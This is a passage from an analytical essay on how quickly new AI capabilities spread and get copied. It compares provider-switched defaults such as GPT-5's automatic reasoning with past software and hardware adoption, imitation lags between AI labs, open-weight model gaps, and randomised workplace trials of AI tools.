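Existing users got the better translations immediately, but extra use took longer, as people who had given up on the service had to find out that it had improved. Raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and Google considered a gain of 0.1 enough to launch. Almost every language pair gained more than 0.5, and some gained as much as they had in the previous ten years combined. Daily English–Korean translations on Android phones rose by 75% in six months, but Google presumably picked a flattering example, so most pairs probably grew less.

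ChatGPT is a cleaner test of whether it matters who does the switching, because for months anyone could select the better model. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem before answering, which helps with hard questions. Starting in January 2025, free users could choose one. By August, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan used one on a given day.

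On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5, which its *Model Release Notes* describe as a single system that switches automatically, and made it the default for all logged-in users. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that daily use of reasoning models had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus users (quoted in Willison, 2025). The share of free users was at least seven times what it had reached in the previous six months, when they had to choose a reasoning model from a menu. Fast Company (2025) took the pre-launch figures as a sign that many people weren't using AI to its fullest extent.

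These are a company's own figures from a launch week, when people try things out of curiosity. 9to5Mac (2025) reported that the automatic switch was broken for much of the first day. Plus users could still select the reasoning mode themselves, so part of their increase may have come from deliberate choices. The low share among free users may not reflect a failure to adopt, since someone who wants a recipe gains little from a slower answer. Still, a sevenfold rise in three days is hard to explain unless many people had been going without something they would accept if it took no effort.

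### How long a default lasts

A provider can reverse a default as easily as it can set one. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to the reasoning model, though users could still select it from a menu, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* noted that the change also saved money, and that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users never checking which model they had. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced a newer default model and unlimited text chats for free users, who had to press a "Think" button for deeper reasoning.

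Use of reasoning models by free users therefore rose sharply and probably fell again, although the models were no less capable. The S-shaped curve in the previous section can't describe this, because it only rises. Physical inventions rarely behaved this way, since a farmer who had bought a tractor kept it when the maker's costs went up, whereas OpenAI keeps paying for the extra computing in every longer answer.

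Some users also resisted the change. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, a model many people had grown attached to, and VentureBeat reported within days that OpenAI was restoring it for all paying customers. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. In January 2026 it also cut the time its reasoning model normally spent on an answer, because users preferred faster responses. A capability that makes people wait may not last as a default, just as a model that took ten seconds a sentence would have been too slow for Google Translate.

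Despite these complications, no physical invention has reached so many people so quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 to paying customers on 7 October 2026 and planned to start releasing it to free users the next day. Paying users got a version called Sol and free users got one called Luna, so anyone measuring how far GPT-6 has spread would first have to decide whether to count both.

### Products that individuals choose

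VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Small computers already existed, and VisiCalc unlocked them by giving businesses a reason to buy one. The program cost about $100, but a suitable computer cost many times more. VisiCalc sold roughly 700,000 copies in six years, or fewer than one for every hundred American workers. The number of spreadsheet users was higher, because people also made unpaid copies and rivals such as Lotus 1-2-3 sold well from 1983.

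The web browser had a similar effect on the internet. Mosaic, the first widely popular browser, came out in 1993 and was free for personal use. Around half of American adults were online by 2000. Copying Mosaic cost nothing, but a new user needed a computer, a modem and a phone line, and there had to be websites worth visiting.

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, when most people in rich countries already had a suitable device and a connection. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses European survey data that allow a direct comparison with the internet. In Greece in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, 44% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. Internet use there reached the same level in 2010, 17 years after the release of the Mosaic browser.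 In Spain, the internet took ten years to reach AI's 2025 level.

Much of ChatGPT's lead comes from the internet already being in place. Many VisiCalc buyers needed a computer and Mosaic users needed a modem, but ChatGPT users mostly had to form a new habit. A new AI capability that individuals choose for themselves would have the same advantage, and would also reach people who already have an account.

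### Changes that organisations must make themselves

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006, and a customer could open an account in minutes. In 2023, about 45% of EU firms with ten or more employees paid for any cloud service, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and many of them bought only email or file storage. Netflix decided to move to the cloud in 2008, after a database failure, and finished in early 2016. It chose to rebuild nearly all of its programs to suit the cloud instead of copying them over unchanged. Factory owners had faced much the same choice between putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been and rearranging the whole plant.

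Hospitals took longer to adopt electronic health records. Working systems existed by the early 1970s, including one that doctors in Indianapolis started in 1972, but by 2008 only about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic system. A hospital that installs one has to change how doctors order tests and how nurses record medicines, and move or scan old paper files. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors large payments for using electronic records, and later cut the Medicare payments of those that didn't. By 2015 about 84% of hospitals had a basic system.

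Python is a free programming language. Its maintainers released Python 3 in December 2008, knowing that many programs written for Python 2 wouldn't run on it without changes. The new version treated text differently from raw data, so programmers often had to work out what old code was supposed to do. They also depended on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain, and couldn't easily switch until those libraries did. The maintainers planned to end support for Python 2 in 2015 but postponed it to 2020. In a 2017 survey by JetBrains and the Python Software Foundation, about three quarters of programmers mainly used Python 3.

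The main specification for IPv6, the new standard for internet addresses, was published in 1998. The older standard allows only about 4 billion addresses, so they were bound to run out. By 2024 about 45% of Google's visitors connected through IPv6. The two standards aren't directly compatible, so a network that adopts the new one usually has to keep the old one working as well. Network operators also found a way to share one old address among many devices, which made the shortage bearable. Jio, an Indian mobile operator that built a new network in the 2010s, had no old customers or equipment to convert and used IPv6 from the start. India became one of the countries where IPv6 is most common.

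### Does the delay grow with what has to change?

| Case | What the adopter had to change | Start | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation, Chinese to English | Nothing | September 2016 | All translations in Google's apps | Immediate |
| Neural translation, other languages | Nothing | September 2016 | 97 languages covered | 11 months |
| Reasoning models selected by hand | A menu setting | January 2025 | Under 1% of free users a day | 6 months |
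| Reasoning models selected automatically | Nothing | August 2025 | 7% of free users a day | 3 days |
| Spreadsheet | Computer and skills | 1979 | 700,000 copies of VisiCalc | 6 years |
| Web browser | Computer and connection | 1993 | Half of American adults online | 7 years |
| ChatGPT | Habits | November 2022 | A third of EU adults using generative AI | Under 3 years |
| Cloud computing | Programs, data and contracts | 2006 | 45% of EU firms | 17 years |
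| Electronic health records | Records and clinical work | 1972 | 84% of American hospitals | 43 years |
| Python 3 | Old code and libraries | 2008 | 75% of surveyed programmers | 9 years |
| IPv6 | Network equipment and settings | 1998 | 45% of Google's visitors | 26 years |

The milestones differ too much for an exact comparison, but the rough order is clear. Changes that the provider made took days or months, products that individuals chose took a few years, and changes inside organisations took about a decade or more. The cost of copying was close to zero in every case, so it can't explain this order. Python 3 and IPv6 were free to use, yet they took longer to spread than the spreadsheet or the browser, whose users often had to buy hardware. Low copying costs may still explain why software tends to spread faster than machines.

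Instagram moved its enormous Python program to Python 3 in about ten months around 2016. Since this was one of the harder conversions, most of the nine-year delay must have been waiting rather than work.

A simple comparison shows why waiting can be sensible. Suppose switching would bring a firm a benefit of *B* a year. It costs *M₀* to switch now and *M₁* to switch next year. Ignoring interest, the firm gains by waiting when

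*M₀ − M₁ > B*.

If converting an old program costs $100,000 now and will cost $60,000 next year, once other people have updated the libraries, waiting a year saves $40,000. A firm that expects to gain $10,000 a year from the new version should wait, but one that expects to gain $200,000 a year should switch at once. Python 3 was a modest improvement for most users, so many waited. The benefit of IPv6 was small partly because it depended on other networks switching too.

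A missing AI capability would raise *B* suddenly, perhaps by a lot, and neither Python 3 nor IPv6 did that for most of its users. They are good evidence that free software can spread slowly, but weak evidence that a very valuable capability would. But if AI keeps making its own integration cheaper, *M* also falls quickly, and some firms will wait for it to fall further even when the benefit is already large. The firm in Aschenbrenner's example, which waited for a drop-in worker and was ready first, gained from waiting in the same way.

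Video calling during the pandemic is the clearest exception to the pattern. Firms had already been able to hold meetings over the internet for well over a decade. Zoom, which launched in 2013, reported about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, counting a person once for each meeting they joined. Organisations changed their meeting habits, training and security rules within weeks, which would normally take years.

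Three things made this possible. The old way of working became unavailable, which made *B* very large. Everyone switched at once, so nobody had to wait for colleagues or customers. And a video call needs a link and a camera but no access to a firm's records, so organisations had less to change than one might expect. An AI unlock would only partly share the first condition, because the people who did the work before would still be there. Competition might put similar pressure on firms, but a rival's lower costs take longer to hurt a firm than a closed office does.

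The adoption of health records also shows how far outside pressure can shorten a delay. Switching was no easier for hospitals after 2009, but they had a strong financial reason to do it. How hard it is to switch depends on how much an adopter has to change, while how long people put it off depends on the benefit and on whether anyone pushes them to switch.

### Where a new AI capability would fit

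The same capability could spread in several ways at once, depending on the product that contains it.

| Form of the capability | Who has to act | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers in an existing chat window | The provider | Neural translation |
| A mode that users must select | Each user, every time | Reasoning models before GPT-5 |
| An assistant that reads a person's own email and calendar | Each user, who has to connect accounts | ChatGPT itself |
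| An agent that works in a company's systems | Managers, IT and security staff | Cloud computing and health records |

OpenAI's releases in 2026 fit this division fairly well. In May it gave every ChatGPT user a more accurate default model. But according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the enhanced personalisation, which drew on people's own information, went first to paying individuals on the web, with free users and businesses to follow.

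In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and have their own computer in the cloud. A user has to give the dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and decide what it may do alone. OpenAI released dots gradually to subscribers on two of its more expensive plans and at first excluded individual subscribers in most of Europe. For large organisations, dots were a trial feature that was off by default. Ordinary model upgrades can also depend on an organisation's settings. Administrators could turn on access to GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released the same day for its work and coding tools, and access to GPT-6 in the chat window depended on similar settings.

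People with free accounts therefore get better answers unless OpenAI decides otherwise, while employees of large firms get an agent only if their firm allows it. The firms' caution is reasonable, because an agent that can change records can do more damage than a wrong answer that a person reads before acting on it.

If the missing capability arrives in January 2027 and spreads as neural translation did, most users of the main chatbots will have it by the end of that year. If it spreads as ChatGPT did, about a third of people will be using it by late 2029. If it spreads as cloud computing did, 45% of firms will be using it by 2044. The last date is probably too late, because adoption lags have been shrinking. Comin and Hobijn found that the lags for countries shrank by 4.3 years per decade. Their data can't show whether the same trend holds for firms, but if it does, the 17 years that the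 cloud took would shrink to about eight for a technology that arrived 21 years later, and the date would be 2035.

Small firms may behave more like individuals. The owner of a five-person business can connect an agent to the accounts in an afternoon, without a security team to consult. Like Jio, the business also has fewer old systems to convert. An agent that was good at setting itself up would extend some of this advantage to larger firms, but they would still have to decide what it may see and do. Such decisions also caused part of the delay with health records and the cloud.

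Employees can also use some of the capability at work, but only as a better assistant, long before their firm approves an agent. Doctors who consult ChatGPT informally already do this.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

The cases above leave out nearly all the software that people tried and abandoned, or never tried. Google Wave, which combined email with chat, cost nothing to copy, but Google stopped developing it in 2010, about a year after unveiling it. Suppose ten free products come out, two reach half their intended users within two years and the other eight never do. A list of the two successes gives an average delay of at most two years, but an eleventh product would probably never reach half its intended users. A forecast about an AI unlock partly avoids this problem because it assumes the capability is useful, but a useful capability can still lose out to a rival way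 of doing the work.

The list also favors famous cases. People remember Python 3 and IPv6 because they spread slowly, and the first months of ChatGPT because it spread quickly. Hundreds of ordinary upgrades inside companies took more than a day but less than a decade, and their dates are not well known. Leaving them out makes the gap between fast and slow software look wider than it is.

Sorting cases after seeing the results also makes any pattern look stronger. One could easily move video calling out of the organisational cases by arguing that it needed little integration, and the pattern would then have no obvious exception. IPv6 could move too, because it was an organisational change for phone operators but a provider's change for their users, who did nothing when their operator adopted it.

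Gaps in the data can bias even a careful comparison. Watanabe tried to match generative AI use in each of 35 countries in 2025 to the year when internet use there was at a similar level, but could do so for only 16. In most of the others, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, internet use was already well above that level when usable survey data began. The matched countries, such as Greece, were mostly ones where the internet had spread late, so AI's lead over the internet looks larger than it would elsewhere.

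A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at how fast they spread, for example by following every change that one provider made in a year. OpenAI's release notes are fairly close to such a list, because they include features that the company later withdrew, such as voice conversations in its Mac app and a "Nerdy" personality setting. The notes give release dates but rarely the number of people who used each feature, so outsiders can't measure how fast the features spread.

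## How quickly competitors copy AI capabilities and physical inventions

OpenAI could switch its users to a reasoning model in a day, but it could also switch them back, raise the price or keep the model from some customers. How fast a new capability spreads therefore depends partly on the imitation lag, the time before another company offers something comparable. This lag once lasted decades for physical products and now tends to last months for AI models.

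### How long rivals took to copy physical products

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States and the entry of later competitors. The average was almost 33 years around 1900 and only 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which removed much of the cost advantage of being first, and some of it to growing markets.

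In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of copying the other 14. On average, a copy cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long, counting everything from research to building the plant and starting to sell. But for about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, usually because of know-how, the experience of making related products that a firm doesn't write down in its patents.

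Patents often did little to slow copying. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%, but by about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition competitors could otherwise work out cheaply. Firms thought patents had delayed rivals by less than a few months for about half the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Patenting would have made two products easier to copy, because it would have required disclosing what had been kept secret.

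Secrets also leak, and Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year. How long customers wait for a copy depends heavily on which of these leaks prompts a rival to start. If a firm spends five years on a product and copying takes 70% as long, a rival needs three and a half years. If the firm commits to developing the product at the end of the second year, a rival that hears of the decision 15 months later and starts at once will release its copy 21 months after the original goes on sale. A rival that first studies the finished product for a year will release its copy four and a half years after the original.

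Rivals often have reasons to wait. Balzano and Giachetti, in *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective*, review decades of research and sort the causes of delay by whether a firm has noticed the innovation, wants to copy it and is able to. A firm may know about a new product but wait to see whether it sells. Firms also differ in their ability to copy. Balzano and Giachetti suggest that a phone maker with its own design team might copy a new feature within months, while one with fewer resources might take years.

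Even the 3.4 years covers only the time until competitors arrived, and a whole industry takes longer to start using a new technique. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tracked the spread of twelve important innovations among American coal, steel, railway and brewing companies. It generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in an industry to adopt an innovation.

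### How long rivals took to match AI models

Reasoning models are a good example of how quickly competitors copy an AI capability because the first one has a clear release date. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model that December. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights, and by the end of February both xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models too.

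By Agarwal and Gort's measure, rivals took three or four months to copy o1, less than a tenth of the 3.4 years Agarwal and Gort found for 1967 to 1986. But that interval had already fallen about tenfold over roughly 80 years, halving about every 24 years. If the trend had continued, a product launched in 2024 would have had its first competitor after 10 or 11 months. By that standard, rivals copied reasoning models about three times as fast as expected, which is impressive but much less so than a factor of ten. The trend is rough because it rests on two averages, and o1 is a single famous case.

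How soon a competitor enters the market is weak evidence of how good its copy is. Anthropic and Google both opened chatbots to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. But OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and nobody else had a better model for almost a year. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test in which they write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model but didn't fully catch up with closed models.

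Epoch AI measures the quality of AI models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score. It found that GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each.

The seven-week figure mostly shows how often the leading company improved its own product. The news site The Decoder described the lead as changing hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model was replacing another, as when o1 replaced o1-mini. Going by Epoch AI's scores in mid-2026, OpenAI's models led for all but a month or two between September 2024 and June 2026.

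The table shows how long another company took to reach the same score, based on the scores and release dates that Epoch AI lists.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to score as high | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
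| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

GPT-4's lag is close to what the trend for physical products would predict, and later lags are much shorter. The exact numbers of days are not very reliable, because Epoch AI sometimes recalculates its scores and ignores whether a difference is statistically significant. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In a later calculation, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and each model's uncertainty range was more than ten points wide.

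Three months is also too short for Google to have studied GPT-5 and then built Gemini 3 Pro in response, so Google must have been working on it already. Balzano and Giachetti wouldn't call this imitation, since they require a firm to be deliberately reproducing something a particular rival has done. Customers get a second supplier either way, but the distinction matters for a forecast about an unlock. When every large company is pursuing the same idea, the others will succeed soon after the first. If the missing capability came from an idea that only one company had taken seriously, the others would start from further back, and GPT-4's 352 days might be a better guide.

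### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model does more to spread a capability than another closed model would, because any company with suitable chips can offer it. Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the gap is six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing.

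Other tests give longer gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind at cybersecurity tasks. On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. Public tests may show shorter gaps partly because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap seven or eight months. Tests can also overstate the gap, because an outside hosting company may run a slightly worse version of an open-weight model.

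A model that is a few months behind can still be a lot worse. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a GPT-5.4 result from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

The average gap probably understates the lead a company would have after finding a missing capability. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, argues in *Are open models catching up* that the gap moves in cycles. One company makes a real advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The average mixes the months just after a jump with the months when everyone has caught up, and a missing capability would, by definition, start with a jump.

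Equal test scores also don't guarantee equal usefulness. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed its tests, and two models with the same score could differ a lot in how much of their work people would accept. Agarwal and Gort's interval ends when a competitor enters the market with something it thinks people will buy, even if that product is far worse than the original. A few physical copies were probably poor for years after that.

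There is some direct evidence that trailing models can do practical work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How one company learns from another

The most useful thing to copy is often the knowledge that something works. Suppose a pioneer has ten equally promising research ideas, only one of which will succeed, and each costs $50 million to test. If it tries them one at a time, it will test five or six on average and spend about $275 million. A rival that already knows which one succeeds spends $50 million. When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and with more time to think. It left out most of the details, but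 its rivals now knew which approach to invest in.

DeepSeek then published a paper explaining how it had trained R1, which left anyone copying the model with much less to work out. It had trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check.

In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observed that much engineering know-how is too specialised for anyone to have published it, so engineers ask people they know in rival firms. AI researchers can do the same, or move to a rival themselves. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, including people who had worked on its reasoning models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored about three points below the leading model on Epoch AI's index. Meta also spent heavily on computing, so outsiders can't tell how much the hiring contributed.

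Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, has no close physical equivalent. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves a lot of trial and error. If the developer's own model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts to get one correct solution to learn from. If a rival's model solves the problem half the time, about two requests are enough. An engineer who dismantles a competitor's engine learns how it works but still has to build one, whereas a developer can use the answers from a rival's model directly as training data.

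DeepSeek used distillation openly when it released R1, training six smaller models on R1's answers. That month, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had also trained on OpenAI's outputs, a claim that is harder for outsiders to check. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation doesn't fully explain the success of Chinese open-weight models, because the companies also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power. It says distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and one close to the best. Sequoia has an interest in the subject because it invests in AI companies, but the distinction seems technically right to me, since a weak model trained on good answers is still limited by its size and earlier training.

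Copying has also become easier because companies now make more of their progress after the first, most expensive phase of training. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point to Fast Company Middle East. A company can start with a good open-weight model and train it further without paying to train one from scratch.

### What slows copying

OpenAI showed o1's users a summary of its reasoning but hid the reasoning itself. Competitors could collect the model's answers but not the reasoning steps, which are more useful for training. Cloud delivery can get a capability to users in a day, and it also helps the company keep the design secret. A competitor could buy a new machine and take it apart, but it can only send questions to a model that stays on the provider's servers.

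A company can withhold a model altogether or give it only to selected customers, sometimes for safety reasons. Competitors then have few outputs to train on and may not know what the model can do. Withholding also makes the leaders look closer to everyone else than they are. Claude Mythos Preview had the longest time horizon in METR's figures, but Epoch AI's index has no score for it. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short.

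Companies need computing power to develop AI, much as they need tooling and factories to make physical products. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with less computing power can run fewer experiments and train only smaller models.

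But matching a capability seems to take much less computing than reaching it first. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored about two points lower. If the estimates are roughly right, it used about an eleventh of the computing. The comparison leaves out experiments and failed attempts, and it overstates how close Moonshot came if Kimi K2.5 did better on public tests than it does in use.

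In October 2022 the United States tried to worsen the shortage for Chinese companies by restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes these controls and the launch of ChatGPT a month later as twin shocks to Chinese developers, who scrambled to build their own models. Chinese companies have since made most of the leading open-weight models, so the controls didn't stop them from copying. Nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls. A chip shortage may hurt a company more when it serves millions of customers than when it trains a single model. Publishing the weights partly avoids that problem, since foreign companies with plenty of chips can then run the model for their own customers.

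### More suppliers, shorter leads

Quick copying speeds the spread of a capability mainly by lowering its price. Epoch AI wrote in January 2025 that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In the earlier example, the computing cost of a $40 task took between one and four and a half years to fall from $300 to $30, depending on how fast prices fell, and the firm had to wait until then. If a rival offered the same ability for a thirtieth of the original $300, the computing would cost $10, and the firm could switch as soon as the rival appeared. Reductions of that size are unusual, and R1 wasn't quite as good as the model it undercut.

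With several suppliers, one company's decision also holds back fewer people. If a provider removes a capability, raises its price or runs out of chips, customers can switch to another, and a firm that already has an open model's weights can keep running it. In 2025, the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That is a long time in AI, but tractors and telephone exchanges took far longer to become cheap enough for small users.

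The first company to develop a capability may lose its lead before many customers are ready to buy its product. If the gaps in the table hold, a large firm that needs nine months to approve a new AI agent will have several comparable products to choose from by the time it signs. Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to protect an advantage based on a fixed level of ability, and has to keep improving its models or compete on other things, such as how well they connect to customers' systems. Competition over those connections would help with integration, which is the slow part of adoption for most organisations.

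A short lead could also discourage companies from inventing things. Mansfield's evidence is mixed. Firms in his study routinely launched products that they knew others could copy for about two thirds of the cost, because they expected to profit anyway. But they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without the patent, and most of those were drugs, which are expensive to develop and easy to copy. AI models increasingly share both traits. So far the leading AI companies have responded by spending more, though they have also become more secretive about how their models work. A company with a valuable new capability might use it internally for a while before selling it.

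## What controlled experiments show about access, use and replacement

A large firm that can choose among several comparable AI products still can't tell in advance what its staff will do with the one it buys. Controlled experiments can answer part of that question. Researchers give a tool to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who didn't get it, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. Ordinary usage records are weaker evidence, because people who pick up a new tool early may have worked differently anyway.

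### Who uses a tool that arrives in their email

Microsoft's Copilot adds a language model to Outlook, Teams and Word, which many office workers already have open all day. In a trial that ran between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*).

Putting Copilot inside familiar programs got more than 90% of the workers with access to try it at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of the weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% just after the licences arrived and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

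A person's employer explained about 26% of the variation in Copilot use, more than anything else the researchers could measure. How the person had worked before the trial explained 12%, and industry explained under 5%. The average worker used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Everyone had the same software, so firms probably differed in things like training and management, which the researchers couldn't observe.

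All the firms had volunteered to be early adopters, so their use may have been higher than it would be elsewhere. On the other hand, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), the first report on the trial, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of it because participants had only an even chance of getting a licence.

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email, and access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours. Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours for regular users, meaning those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. This is the 1.3-hour saving divided by 0.36, because access turned roughly 36% of workers into regular users. Dividing this way attributes the whole saving to regular users, so the figure is too high if occasional users also saved time.

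People used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it can summarise the discussion and list next steps, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They also finished about the same number of documents, although regular users completed jointly written ones about 25% faster.

The researchers' preferred explanation for the meetings result is that a worker can reorganise an inbox alone but needs everyone's agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. Another possibility was that Copilot made meetings more useful, so people held more of them and cancelled out any time saved. The researchers thought this less likely because the kinds of meeting people attended hardly changed.

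The trial found no clear difference between people with more colleagues who also had Copilot and people with fewer. This is weak evidence against the coordination explanation, because even in the better-equipped groups only about 37% of close colleagues had access. No firm could buy more than 300 licences, so the trial included no fully equipped department.

Trials with programmers show a similar gap between access and use. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) gave a random selection of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer a tool that suggests code as they type. Roughly a third of those offered it never tried it. Those who used it completed about 26% more pull requests, though the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from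 it. This too was work that people could change alone, since a programmer can accept or ignore a suggested line without consulting anyone.

Both sets of trials used models from before 2025, so the size of these effects is now mostly of historical interest. The result on meetings may hold for longer, because better summaries don't make meetings shorter.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

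In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

Cui and colleagues and METR measured different things, so their results may not conflict. Cui and colleagues counted finished changes, many of them by newer staff, while METR timed people who knew their projects extremely well and so had less to gain from suggestions. The mistaken belief that AI saved time matters for diffusion because a tool can spread when people think it saves time. A firm that asks its staff whether AI helps may also get a confident wrong answer.

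METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI.

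Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so using it on all ten cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer leaves the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 5%.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR calls its results very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

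*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to account for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. It used assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, which it explicitly does not present as a best guess. Some developers report much larger speed-ups in their own work, though the 20% figure applies to the tools of late 2025.

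The difficulty of recruiting developers is some evidence about adoption. Within a year of a trial in which AI had slowed developers down, a growing share of them wouldn't give it up for half their tasks, even if they were paid. Their enthusiasm could still be partly mistaken, as it was in the first trial. As a tool spreads, fewer people are willing to work without it, which also makes its effects harder to study. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

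### Handing a complete piece of work to an AI

All these trials gave people an assistant. Testing a drop-in replacement means removing the person and comparing the results.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel report an experiment at a recruitment firm in which about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start a job and were 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days. When the firm let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI. About 5% of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine.

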